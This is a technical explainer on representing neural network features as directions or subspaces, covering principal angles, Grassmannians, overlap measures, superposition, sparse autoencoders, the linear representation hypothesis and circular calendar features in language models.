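# Subspaces, Grassmannians and Orientation in Neural Network Interpretability

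## Directions, subspaces and the angles between them

Neural network interpretability studies how trained networks represent information and compute with it. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, and most interpretability tools are based on the assumption that each property of the input has a single direction in the space of these lists. Some researchers propose a larger unit, the subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. Comparing two directions takes one angle, comparing two planes takes two, and comparing two k-dimensional subspaces takes k. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* (2025) traces the angles between flat spaces back to Jordan in 1875.

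### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the simplest kind of layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate. The layer's output for one token, called the activation, is a list of d numbers, or a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. The dimension d is 768 in GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model, and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Alibaba.

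A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use. One possible feature is that the subject of a sentence is plural. If the network represents this feature as a direction, there is a unit vector f such that activations lie further along f when the subject is plural. We can then read the feature with a single operation, projection, which multiplies the activation y and f coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The result, f·y, is the signed length of y's shadow on the line through f.

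Levine uses the incomplete sentence "The keys on the table" as an example. An analyst can project the model's activation at the last word onto a direction and check whether the result passes some threshold whenever the subject is plural. If it does, the direction works as a probe. The analyst can also try to steer the model by adding a vector to the activation and checking whether the model then favours "are" over "is". The vector used to detect a feature may differ from the vector used to steer it. A probe may also have picked up only a correlate of the feature, so to learn whether the network uses a direction, the analyst has to intervene by changing the activation along it and watching the output.

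A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to distinguish far more things than their few thousand dimensions would allow if each needed its own perpendicular direction. Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis in 2022, which says that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap slightly. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon with neighbours 72° apart. If features 1 and 2, with unit vectors f₁ and f₂, are both active at strength 1, the activation is f₁ + f₂. Projecting it onto f₁ gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the correct 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

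High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly orthogonal directions. The number of unit vectors that fit into d dimensions with all pairwise dot products at most ε in absolute value grows exponentially in ε²d. If at most s of m features are active on any input and their directions are suitably random, a dimension of order s·log(m/s) is enough to recover all their strengths exactly. This result from compressed sensing assumes that the directions are already known, but an analyst with a trained network has only its weights and the activations it produces.

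Researchers usually try to find the directions from the activations alone by training a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation y into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction from a set called the dictionary and adds up the results, so that y ≈ x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + … Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, on many recorded activations, to reduce both the reconstruction error and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a given coefficient is large and try to name the feature. The directions are often easier to interpret than single neurons (the raw coordinates of a layer), but Levine leaves open whether they are features that the network uses or just a convenient way to describe its activations. Classical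 theorems guarantee recovery when the true coefficients are exactly sparse and well spread across the dictionary, but the features of a real network tend to occur together.

### Subspaces, bases and projectors

Each dictionary entry in a standard sparse autoencoder is one vector. A property that takes two coordinates to specify, such as a position on a circle, is naturally represented in a plane because it does not fit on one line.

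A k-dimensional subspace consists of all weighted sums of k linearly independent vectors. The simplest description is an orthonormal basis, a set of k mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, written as the columns of a d-by-k matrix U. But every subspace of two or more dimensions has infinitely many orthonormal bases, because rotating the basis vectors together within the subspace gives another one.

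Comparing subspaces one basis vector at a time can be misleading, because the same subspace has many bases. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the coordinate axes of a four-dimensional space, and suppose that one analyst describes a plane by the basis (e₁, e₂) while another describes the same plane by (e₂, −e₁), which is the first basis rotated by 90°. The cosine between their first vectors is 0, and so is the cosine between their second vectors, so a vector-by-vector comparison finds no overlap even though the planes are identical. Matching the vectors in a different order would fix this case, but it would not help if the second basis were rotated by 45°, because every vector of one basis would then be at 45° to every vector of the other (ignoring signs). A similar mismatch can easily occur in practice with principal component analysis, a standard method that returns directions in order of how much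 the data vary along them. When two of the variances are nearly equal, the method picks the corresponding axes almost arbitrarily, so a rerun on fresh data may return the same plane with different axes.

The projector removes the ambiguity. It is the d-by-d matrix P = UUᵀ, where Uᵀ is U with rows and columns swapped, and it sends every vector to the nearest point of the subspace. Replacing U with another basis UR, where R is a k-by-k rotation or reflection, gives URRᵀUᵀ, which equals UUᵀ because RRᵀ is the identity. Both analysts above therefore get the same matrix, with 1, 1, 0, 0 down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook* (Bendokat, Zimmermann and Absil, 2020) develops the theory using both bases and projectors and shows how to convert between them. Unlike a wedge product, a projector does not preserve the handedness of the basis.

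The Grassmannian Gr(k,d) is the space of all k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. (Bendokat and colleagues write the two numbers in the opposite order.) Gr(1,3) is the set of lines through the origin in ordinary space. Two angles, such as latitude and longitude, fix such a line, so Gr(1,3) is two-dimensional. In general the dimension is k(d−k), because each of the k basis vectors can tilt towards any of the d−k directions outside the subspace, while rotating the vectors within the subspace leaves it unchanged. Planes in four dimensions therefore form a four-dimensional Grassmannian. The four-dimensional subspaces of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's 5,120-dimensional activation space form a Grassmannian of dimension 4 × 5,116 = 20,464.

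### Principal angles

To compare two k-dimensional subspaces, look for the unit vector in each that brings the two closest together. The angle between these vectors is the smallest principal angle. Then set both vectors aside and search again among the vectors perpendicular to them, and continue until k pairs are complete. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, give this definition along with the shortcut that replaces the search:

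1. Take an orthonormal basis of each subspace, as the columns of matrices U and V.
2. Multiply to get UᵀV, a k-by-k table of the cosines between every vector of U and every vector of V.
3. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₖ of this table. All of them lie between 0 and 1.
4. Take arccosines: θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The shortcut works because a singular value decomposition writes UᵀV as AΣBᵀ, where A and B are k-by-k rotations or reflections and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The columns of UA and VB are new orthonormal bases of the same two subspaces. Column i of UA is at an angle of θᵢ to column i of VB and perpendicular to VB's other columns. Because the decomposition finds these bases, the choice of starting bases does not affect the angles. For the two analysts whose bases differ by a quarter turn, UᵀV has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Its singular values are both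 1, so both principal angles are 0°, as expected for two bases of the same plane.

For an example with more to it, keep U as the plane of e₁ and e₂, and let V be the plane of the vectors

v₁ = cos 30° e₁ + sin 30° e₃ and v₂ = cos 60° e₂ + sin 60° e₄.

The example needs four dimensions because two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share at least a line, so their smallest principal angle is zero. The vector v₁ is e₁ tilted out of the plane by 30°, and v₂ is e₂ tilted out of the plane by 60° in a perpendicular direction. The matrix UᵀV has 0.866 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These two numbers are also its singular values, so the principal angles are 30° and 60°.

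All of this relies on the ordinary dot product in the coordinates the network happens to use, and researchers disagree about whether those are the right coordinates.

### Distances and overlap

Researchers usually want one number for a pair of subspaces, and there are several ways to get one from the k angles.

The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path through the Grassmannian, √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²), with the angles in radians. Along this path, each principal vector of the first subspace turns at a steady rate towards its partner in the second, and all of them arrive together (Mandolesi, 2025, *Asymmetric Geometry of Total Grassmannians*). Halfway from U to V in the example, the plane has tilted by 15° and 30°. The full distance is √((π/6)² + (π/3)²), or about 1.17. The distance is largest when the subspaces are completely perpendicular, where it equals √k·π/2, or about 2.22 for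 planes.

If P and Q are the projectors onto the two subspaces, the projection distance is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P − Q, divided by √2. It equals √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ). In the example it is √(0.25 + 0.75) = 1, and the maximum possible is 1.41.

Projector overlap, unlike projection distance, is higher for more similar subspaces. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track how further training moves the subspaces behind particular behaviours of language models. The overlap is tr(PQ)/k, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles. Identical subspaces score 1 and orthogonal ones 0. In the example, the overlap is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. The squared projection distance is k times (1 − overlap), so for a known k either measure can be calculated from the other, and reporting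 both adds no information.

Any single number hides something. Each of these pairs of planes in four dimensions has an overlap of exactly 0.5:

| Principal angles | Mean angle | Projector overlap | Projection distance | Mean cosine | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°, 45° | 45° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 30°, 60° | 45° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| 0°, 90° | 45° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.57 |

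Two planes with principal angles of 0° and 90° share one line and are otherwise perpendicular. If they represented two concepts, the shared line would suggest that the concepts have a component in common. Two planes with principal angles of 45° and 45° share no line, and every direction in one is at 45° to the other. Overlap, projection distance and mean angle are the same for both pairs. The geodesic distance differs, but the full list of angles is more informative and takes no extra work to report.

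Scores from different papers are often not comparable either. Yamagiwa and colleagues sum the squared cosines without dividing by k and call the result the Projection Kernel. When both subspaces take their basis vectors from one orthonormal set, the kernel counts the vectors they share. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, averages the cosines without squaring them. The planes at 30° and 60° have a projector overlap of 0.5, but they would score 1.0 on the kernel and 0.68 on the average cosine. The average cosine and the projector overlap differ by a much larger factor when the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, since a cosine of 0.1 has a square of 0.01. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* uses only the largest angle. The names are also inconsistent. Mandolesi points out that the projection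 distance is also called "chordal", a word that other authors use for a different formula.

Subspaces are also harder to compare when their dimensions differ. The number of principal angles between two subspaces equals the smaller of their dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides the sum of squared cosines by that smaller dimension, so an overlap of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. This is a sensible similarity score, but the corresponding distance violates the triangle inequality. Mandolesi's counterexample is a pair of different lines in one plane. Both lines are at distance zero from the plane, but the distance between them is not zero. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, instead measure the distance from a subspace to a family of subspaces, which reduces to the geodesic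 distance when the dimensions agree. Mandolesi uses an asymmetric distance, in which the distance from V to W measures how far V is from lying inside W and is always at its maximum when V is the larger. Wang and colleagues reduce both subspaces to the smaller dimension, which is easy to compute but loses any information in the discarded directions.

### What counts as a large overlap

An overlap means little until one knows what unrelated subspaces would score. For two k-dimensional subspaces that point in random directions, the expected overlap is k/d. The derivation is short. Averaged over all directions, a random projector Q favours none of them, so its average must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Its diagonal always sums to k, which makes the multiple k/d. The expected value of tr(PQ) is therefore k/d times tr(P), or k²/d, and dividing by k leaves k/d. (With unequal dimensions and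 division by the smaller, the same argument gives the larger dimension over d.)

For two planes in four dimensions, the baseline is 2/4 = 0.5, which is also the overlap in the worked example. The planes in that example therefore overlap no more than random planes do on average.

Chance scores fall quickly and become much less variable as d grows. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive the mean and variance for random subspaces and apply them to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. In GPT2-small, each head reads and writes through subspaces of dimension 64 in a space of 768, so the expected overlap is 64/768, or about 0.083. Their formula gives a standard deviation of only about 0.002, compared with 0.17 for planes in four dimensions. An overlap of 0.10 between two heads would therefore be far above chance. However, Yamagiwa and colleagues advise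 caution about such significance tests, because even the pairs of weight matrices that behave most like random ones show a noticeably different spread from the theoretical one.

Angles in degrees need the same correction. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions have a mean principal angle of about 88.7°. Two such subspaces with a mean angle of 80° would therefore be far closer than chance, even though they would look almost perpendicular to a reader used to three dimensions.

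However, subspaces can easily overlap more than the random baseline. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and used the differences in activation to extract a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four subject areas. The mean overlap between subject areas was 0.513, which is 657 times the random baseline of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. Nearly the same overlap meant nothing in the four-dimensional example. But subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more across subject areas, at 0.801. Nadaf's explanation is that a contrast such as formal versus casual looks much the same in medicine as in code, which is enough to produce a high overlap. The factor of 657 is good evidence that the persona subspaces are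 related to one another but hardly any evidence that they are special, so Nadaf had to check separately how much of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace.

Subspaces fitted to real data provide a harder comparison test than random ones. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) asked whether seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, share a common subspace in the text encoder of an image generator. They compared the principal angles between these categories with those between unrelated harmless categories and those between groups of dog breeds, which form a coherent family. The angles between unsafe categories resembled those between unrelated ones. Park and colleagues also split the example phrases for a single category into two halves and fitted a subspace to each. With few phrases, the two subspaces differed clearly despite being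 meant to represent the same concept, and the angles between them shrank as the researchers added more phrases.

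## The view that single directions are enough

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that each feature has a single direction. Elhage and colleagues put it into its modern form in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify a method and does not test it.

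One reason to expect networks to store features as directions is that each neuron begins by projecting the previous layer's activation onto its own weights, so it can read such a feature in one step. Directions are also convenient for researchers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis that features are directions as the basis for steering, because a single direction would give researchers direct control over the model's output.

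### From word analogies to sparse autoencoders

The evidence goes back to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that they could add and subtract a language model's word vectors in meaningful ways. King minus queen was roughly equal to man minus woman, as if one direction stood for gender. Researchers tested this arithmetic with analogies, using the vectors for three words to predict a fourth, and it worked for only some relations. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one from 2016.

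Linear probes extended the idea from word vectors to the inner layers of networks. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified the disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This gives the hypothesis some support, since what looked like a nonlinear representation was a linear representation of a different feature.

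Park, Choe and Veitch tried to make the hypothesis precise in the same year. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called it "widely believed folk wisdom" and described soon giving up on whether it was true in order to work out what it meant. They defined a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen, and distinguished three senses in which it could be linear. The differences between the paired words might all lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe might measure the concept, or adding a vector might change it. They showed that the three senses coincide under a suitable redefinition of the dot product, but their proof covers only a model's last layer. Experiments usually find that probes and steering work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

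By 2024, researchers could use sparse autoencoders to look for directions without choosing the features in advance. Templeton and colleagues applied one to Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the model's activation along that direction, its answers shifted towards the bridge.

### How many features fit

Elhage and colleagues treated storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly as more or less the same thing. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish the two in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Under linear representation, the activation is a sum z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. Linear accessibility also requires each feature to have a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within some error ε of zᵢ.

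A feature's representation vector and its probe can point in different directions. Suppose that a two-neuron layer represents "about cats" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. A happy text about cats then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto the cat vector gives 1.6 instead of 1, but the probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because it is perpendicular to the "happy" vector. So different features' representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder weights correspond to the representation vectors and the encoder weights to the probes, and researchers have disagreed about which set gives a feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's two vectors can even be almost perpendicular to each other, although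 they have to coincide if all vectors have length at most 1 and the error is close to zero.

Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The compressed-sensing bound mentioned earlier, of order k·log(m/k) neurons, allows any decoding algorithm. Linear decoding requires more neurons: at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary, and order k²·log m are enough.

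The proof that k²·log m neurons are enough is constructive. Fill each of the m representation vectors with random entries of ±1/√d, where d is the number of neurons, and use the same vectors as probes. If every pair of vectors has a dot product below ε/k, the interference from k active features adds up to less than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, random vectors satisfy this condition once

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

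For a million features, with ten active at a time and an error below 0.5, the formula with δ = 0.01 gives 800 × (27.6 + 4.6), or about 25,800 neurons. An error below 0.5 is just enough to distinguish a feature present at strength 1 from an absent one.

| Features | Active at once | Neurons that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 25,800 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 36,800 |
| 1 million | 20 | 103,200 |

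Multiplying the number of features by a thousand increases the number of neurons needed by only 43%, but doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it. Even the smallest figure in the table is about five times the width of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the formula covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random vectors in 5,120 dimensions and ten features active at full strength, most of the interference cancels and the typical error is about √(9/5,120), or 0.04.

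The lower bound has to allow for probes that differ from the representation vectors. The dot products between every probe and every representation vector form an m-by-m matrix of rank at most d. A theorem by Alon implies that a matrix with entries near 1 on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there are then so many interfering pairs that some probe must respond noticeably to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, and when those k features are active together, the error exceeds ε. The bound still holds if the probe has a bias and a standard activation function.

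These results answer the objection that there are too few directions to represent every feature, at least if few features are active at once. They do not show whether trained networks store their features this way.

### Why networks would develop linear structure

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers, the networks behind current language models, must have some linear structure because of their design. Transformers contain nonlinear parts, but attention heads pass information between tokens through a linear map, and the final step multiplies the activation by a matrix to score every possible next token. Suppose one of these maps reads out whether a text concerns France by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector w. "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" then give the same readout only if their activations differ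 in a direction perpendicular to w. The part of the activation that matters for the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context. A feature with K possible values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs just one.

The argument assumes that a linear map can read the feature. It explains why linear methods work on such features, but not which features can be read this way. It also allows the representation of the day of the week to have up to six dimensions, and Saurez and colleagues leave open when a subspace reduces to a single direction.

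Their experiments give the idea moderate support. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear final step with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded too. So a model with a nonlinear readout can develop linear structure but does not have to. In another experiment, Saurez and colleagues used the activation for a word such as "France" as a direction and checked whether it picked out phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With five countries to choose from, the best attention head in Llama 3 8B was right 83% of the time. With six emotions, it was right 52% of the time, while the best head in GPT2-small was right 17% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Since these figures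 are for the best head only, they probably overstate how well the method works.

Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model can represent one relation linearly but not another. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives. The pairs with a linear map were those that often occur together in the training text.

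### Three claims under one name

The obvious challenge to the hypothesis is a feature that seems to need several dimensions, such as a circle of weekdays. Its defenders have a quick reply: directions span every subspace, so a feature that fills a plane is still a combination of two directions. How much this reply saves depends on which of three claims one wants to defend:

1. Features add linearly. The activation for two features is the sum of their separate contributions, and a stronger feature makes a proportionally larger contribution.
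2. Each feature is one-dimensional.
3. Features of this kind explain everything the model does.

In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah separated the first two claims and conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated them. He considers additivity the much deeper claim. If some features turn out to be multidimensional, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if features do not add, researchers have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights. *Beyond Decodability* shows that image models trained from scratch often have features that a linear probe can decode, but do not represent an image as a sum of those features. Such models can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, whereas perfect generalization to new combinations is provably possible when the representation is additive.

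Additivity restricts the shape of multidimensional features but does not rule them out. If scaling an activation changes only the feature's intensity, then every point on a circle of weekdays lies on a ray from the origin that represents a single day, and moving to another day means changing the angle. A probe for Tuesday detects Tuesday's ray, which is why Olah thinks the existing evidence from probes and steering still holds. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Invertible linear maps send lines to lines and k-dimensional subspaces to k-dimensional subspaces, so linearity alone gives no reason to prefer lines.

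The quick reply therefore preserves additivity but not one-dimensionality. As Olah acknowledges, none of the rays in a multidimensional feature is privileged. Two directions can always describe the plane, but if many other pairs would describe it equally well, the two chosen are not features in their own right.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a better defence of the view that features are one-dimensional. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. By construction, every word is a separate feature with its own direction. When the autoencoder compressed the lists into 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the autoencoder gave words that occur together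 similar directions. Interference between these words then helped reconstruction. For example, the presence of "December" made "Christmas" easier to reconstruct. With more dimensions, the month directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. A circle of months inside a language model could therefore consist of twelve one-dimensional features under compression.

But the same paper describes a case this explanation does not cover. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative positions of American cities, using data in which no cities were correlated with each other. The network still learned a map. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and when they removed only those directions, it fell to 22%. Each coordinate can be read along a single direction, but doubling a coordinate gives a different place rather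 than a stronger presence of the same one. Prieto and colleagues suggest that such features may be an exception to additivity in Olah's sense.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the claim that features explain everything. Smith accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many features as directions, but doubts the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith also doubts that every direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If the strong hypothesis were true and every direction had such a meaning, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely, and one could check its safety by going through the list.

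Smith objects that a catalogue can grow without adding understanding. Three colours and three shapes need only six directions, but an oversized sparse autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Smith also objects that a model may use internal variables, like the counter in a program's loop, that correspond to nothing in the input or output. Some knowledge may have no explicit representation. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations, in which case the program may not store the reasons for that choice anywhere.

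None of these objections depends on how many dimensions a feature has, so a catalogue of planes would be incomplete for the same reasons as a catalogue of directions. Smith notes that most of the objections still apply under Olah's broader definition.

### What one-dimensional features would predict

The weak hypothesis predicts very little because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the "some" features it covers. They recommend stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a particular model, layer and dataset, and specifying whether the claim is that a probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. Stated this way, the claim that a feature is one-dimensional makes predictions that a subspace view does not.

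One consequence of this view is that sparse autoencoders should converge. If a model has a definite set of feature directions, two large, well-tuned autoencoders should both find them. In the discussion under the post, Smith said that no one seemed to have found evidence of this even in toy models. If some features are planes, two autoencoders could return different directions that span the same plane. The lack of convergence is therefore evidence against all features being one-dimensional, although defects in the autoencoders could also explain it.

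The two views also differ on what a point between two directions means. If Tuesday and Wednesday are separate one-dimensional features, a point halfway between them should mean a mixture of the two. Olah suggests checking whether such a point instead means "midnight on Tuesday", which would be some evidence of a continuous, multidimensional feature. If the months form a circle only because of compression, the circle should weaken in models with more room to represent them, as it did in the autoencoder.

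A successful probe doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional, because even a multidimensional feature has a direction for any one property chosen in advance. Interventions are more informative. If a feature is one-dimensional, changing the activation along its direction should change everything the model does with that feature, and changing it along other directions should have no further effect on how the model uses the feature.

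## The view that some features need several dimensions

Calendar cycles are the best-known candidates for features that need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that three language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circles, and that two of the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. They first specified when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones.

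### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which the feature is active. They call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift of these numbers splits them into two parts, a and b, that pass at least one of two tests:

1. Independence. Knowing a gives no information about b. In symbols, p(a,b) = p(a)p(b), where p is the probability distribution over the inputs on which the feature is active.
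2. Mixture. The inputs fall into two separate groups, and in one of them b is always zero, so that only a varies.

A feature is irreducible if it fails both tests under every rotation and shift. Latitude and longitude might pass the first test. A dog's breed might pass the second if the model gives every breed its own axis, because only one coordinate is then non-zero at a time. A circle fails the first test because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible heights, so the coordinates are far from independent. It fails the second because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no large share of the inputs fits on a line.

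The definition depends only on the statistics of the inputs, not on how the model uses the feature, a limitation that Engels and colleagues acknowledge. A map of the world would count as two features if latitude and longitude were independent, even if every calculation in the model used both. A Gaussian cloud of points is reducible no matter how many dimensions it fills, because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

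Real activations never pass or fail the tests exactly, so irreducibility is a matter of degree in practice, and Engels and colleagues replace the tests with two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. One artificial feature built to be irreducible scored 2.68 bits and 18%, and a reducible one scored 0.37 bits and 64%. The weekday feature in GPT2-small fell between the two, at 0.95 bits and 48%.

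The rest of the superposition hypothesis needs only a small change. An activation is still the sum of a few features out of many, but each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace, and these subspaces are nearly orthogonal. The number of subspaces that fit still grows exponentially with the dimension of the activation space, but the exponent that Engels and colleagues can guarantee is inversely proportional to the square of the feature's dimension, so for planes it is a quarter of what it is for single directions. Their upper bound is far higher, so the number of planes that can actually fit is unknown.

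### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues started their search for irreducible features from sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary directions could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore expected an autoencoder to learn many directions in the same plane, each similar to its neighbours, and looked for clusters of directions with high cosine similarity. For each cluster, they ran text through the autoencoder, kept only that cluster's share of the reconstruction and plotted it along its principal components.

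Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 directions from one layer of GPT2-small into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, with the values in the right order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how intensely the feature was active, which also set the radius of the circle, so the full shape was closer to a cone. This fits Olah's picture of a multidimensional feature as a set of rays from the origin. In a ranking of all 1,000 clusters by the two scores combined, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. The scores help narrow a search, but several clusters that nobody had picked out by eye ranked above the circles.

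The search of Mistral 7B, a larger model, produced about 2,700 clusters, and the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of them by hand. They found the days and the months again, with "winter" lying between December and January, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some clusters, that most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that the clustering may have missed some features, or that there may not be many to find. The plots showed only two dimensions at a time, and people spot a circle more easily than an unfamiliar shape, so the search was best suited to the kind of feature it found. The search shows that such features exist but gives little idea of how common they are.

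### Moving a day around the circle

A model may never use a circle that appears in a plot. To check, Engels and colleagues gave the models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT2-small got only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

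The researchers then tried to change the two larger models' answers by editing the activation at the starting day or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a plane, where the days were assigned evenly spaced points on a circle. To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle. They also set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, to remove any other information about the original day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than swapping only the five principal components, probably because that swap left traces of the original day elsewhere in the activation.

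They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for weekdays was −2.58, which typically makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. The plane found by clustering gave −2.01, or a factor of about 7. The second result is more impressive because the clustering found its plane in ordinary text, not in the arithmetic prompts. That plane also transferred better between layers. At layer 6 it still gave −2.32, whereas the circle fitted to the prompts at layer 8 gave 0.03, making the two answers about equally likely.

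These edits show that the plane contains enough information to determine the answer, but each day could still have its own direction within that plane. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to a grid of points inside and outside the circle, and the point's angle largely determined Mistral's answer. Seven separate directions could produce the same pattern if each day were the answer in the sector around its own direction.

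Points between the days are more informative. In Mistral, the activation for "very early on Monday" lies on the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" lies on the Tuesday side. We would expect this if the circle represented continuous time, and it is close to the test Olah suggested with "midnight on Tuesday". But Engels and colleagues only observed these positions. They did not move an activation to the midnight position and check whether the model behaved as if it were midnight.

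The answers seem to lie on a circle too, though a simple plot does not show it. The starting day and the number of days account for most of the variation in the activations at the end of the prompt. The researchers used a regression to predict the activations from these two inputs and subtracted the prediction. In what remained at layer 25 of Mistral, the seven possible answers formed a clear circle.

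### What superposition leaves unexplained

The order of the days also fits poorly with the superposition hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis treats overlaps between features as a side effect of limited space, so which features overlap should not matter. Some researchers object that the placement of the feature directions carries meaning of its own.

A description of a layer can list every feature, explain what each one means and record how strongly it is active on each input, yet omit how the features are arranged. Someone rebuilding the layer from this description could give the features any nearly orthogonal directions. The rebuilt space would have all the right features, but the days of the week would no longer lie in order on a circle, so a later layer that relied on the circle could not use the rebuilt space. Including the exact directions would preserve the circle, but a table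 of millions of unexplained numbers would copy the layer without explaining it.

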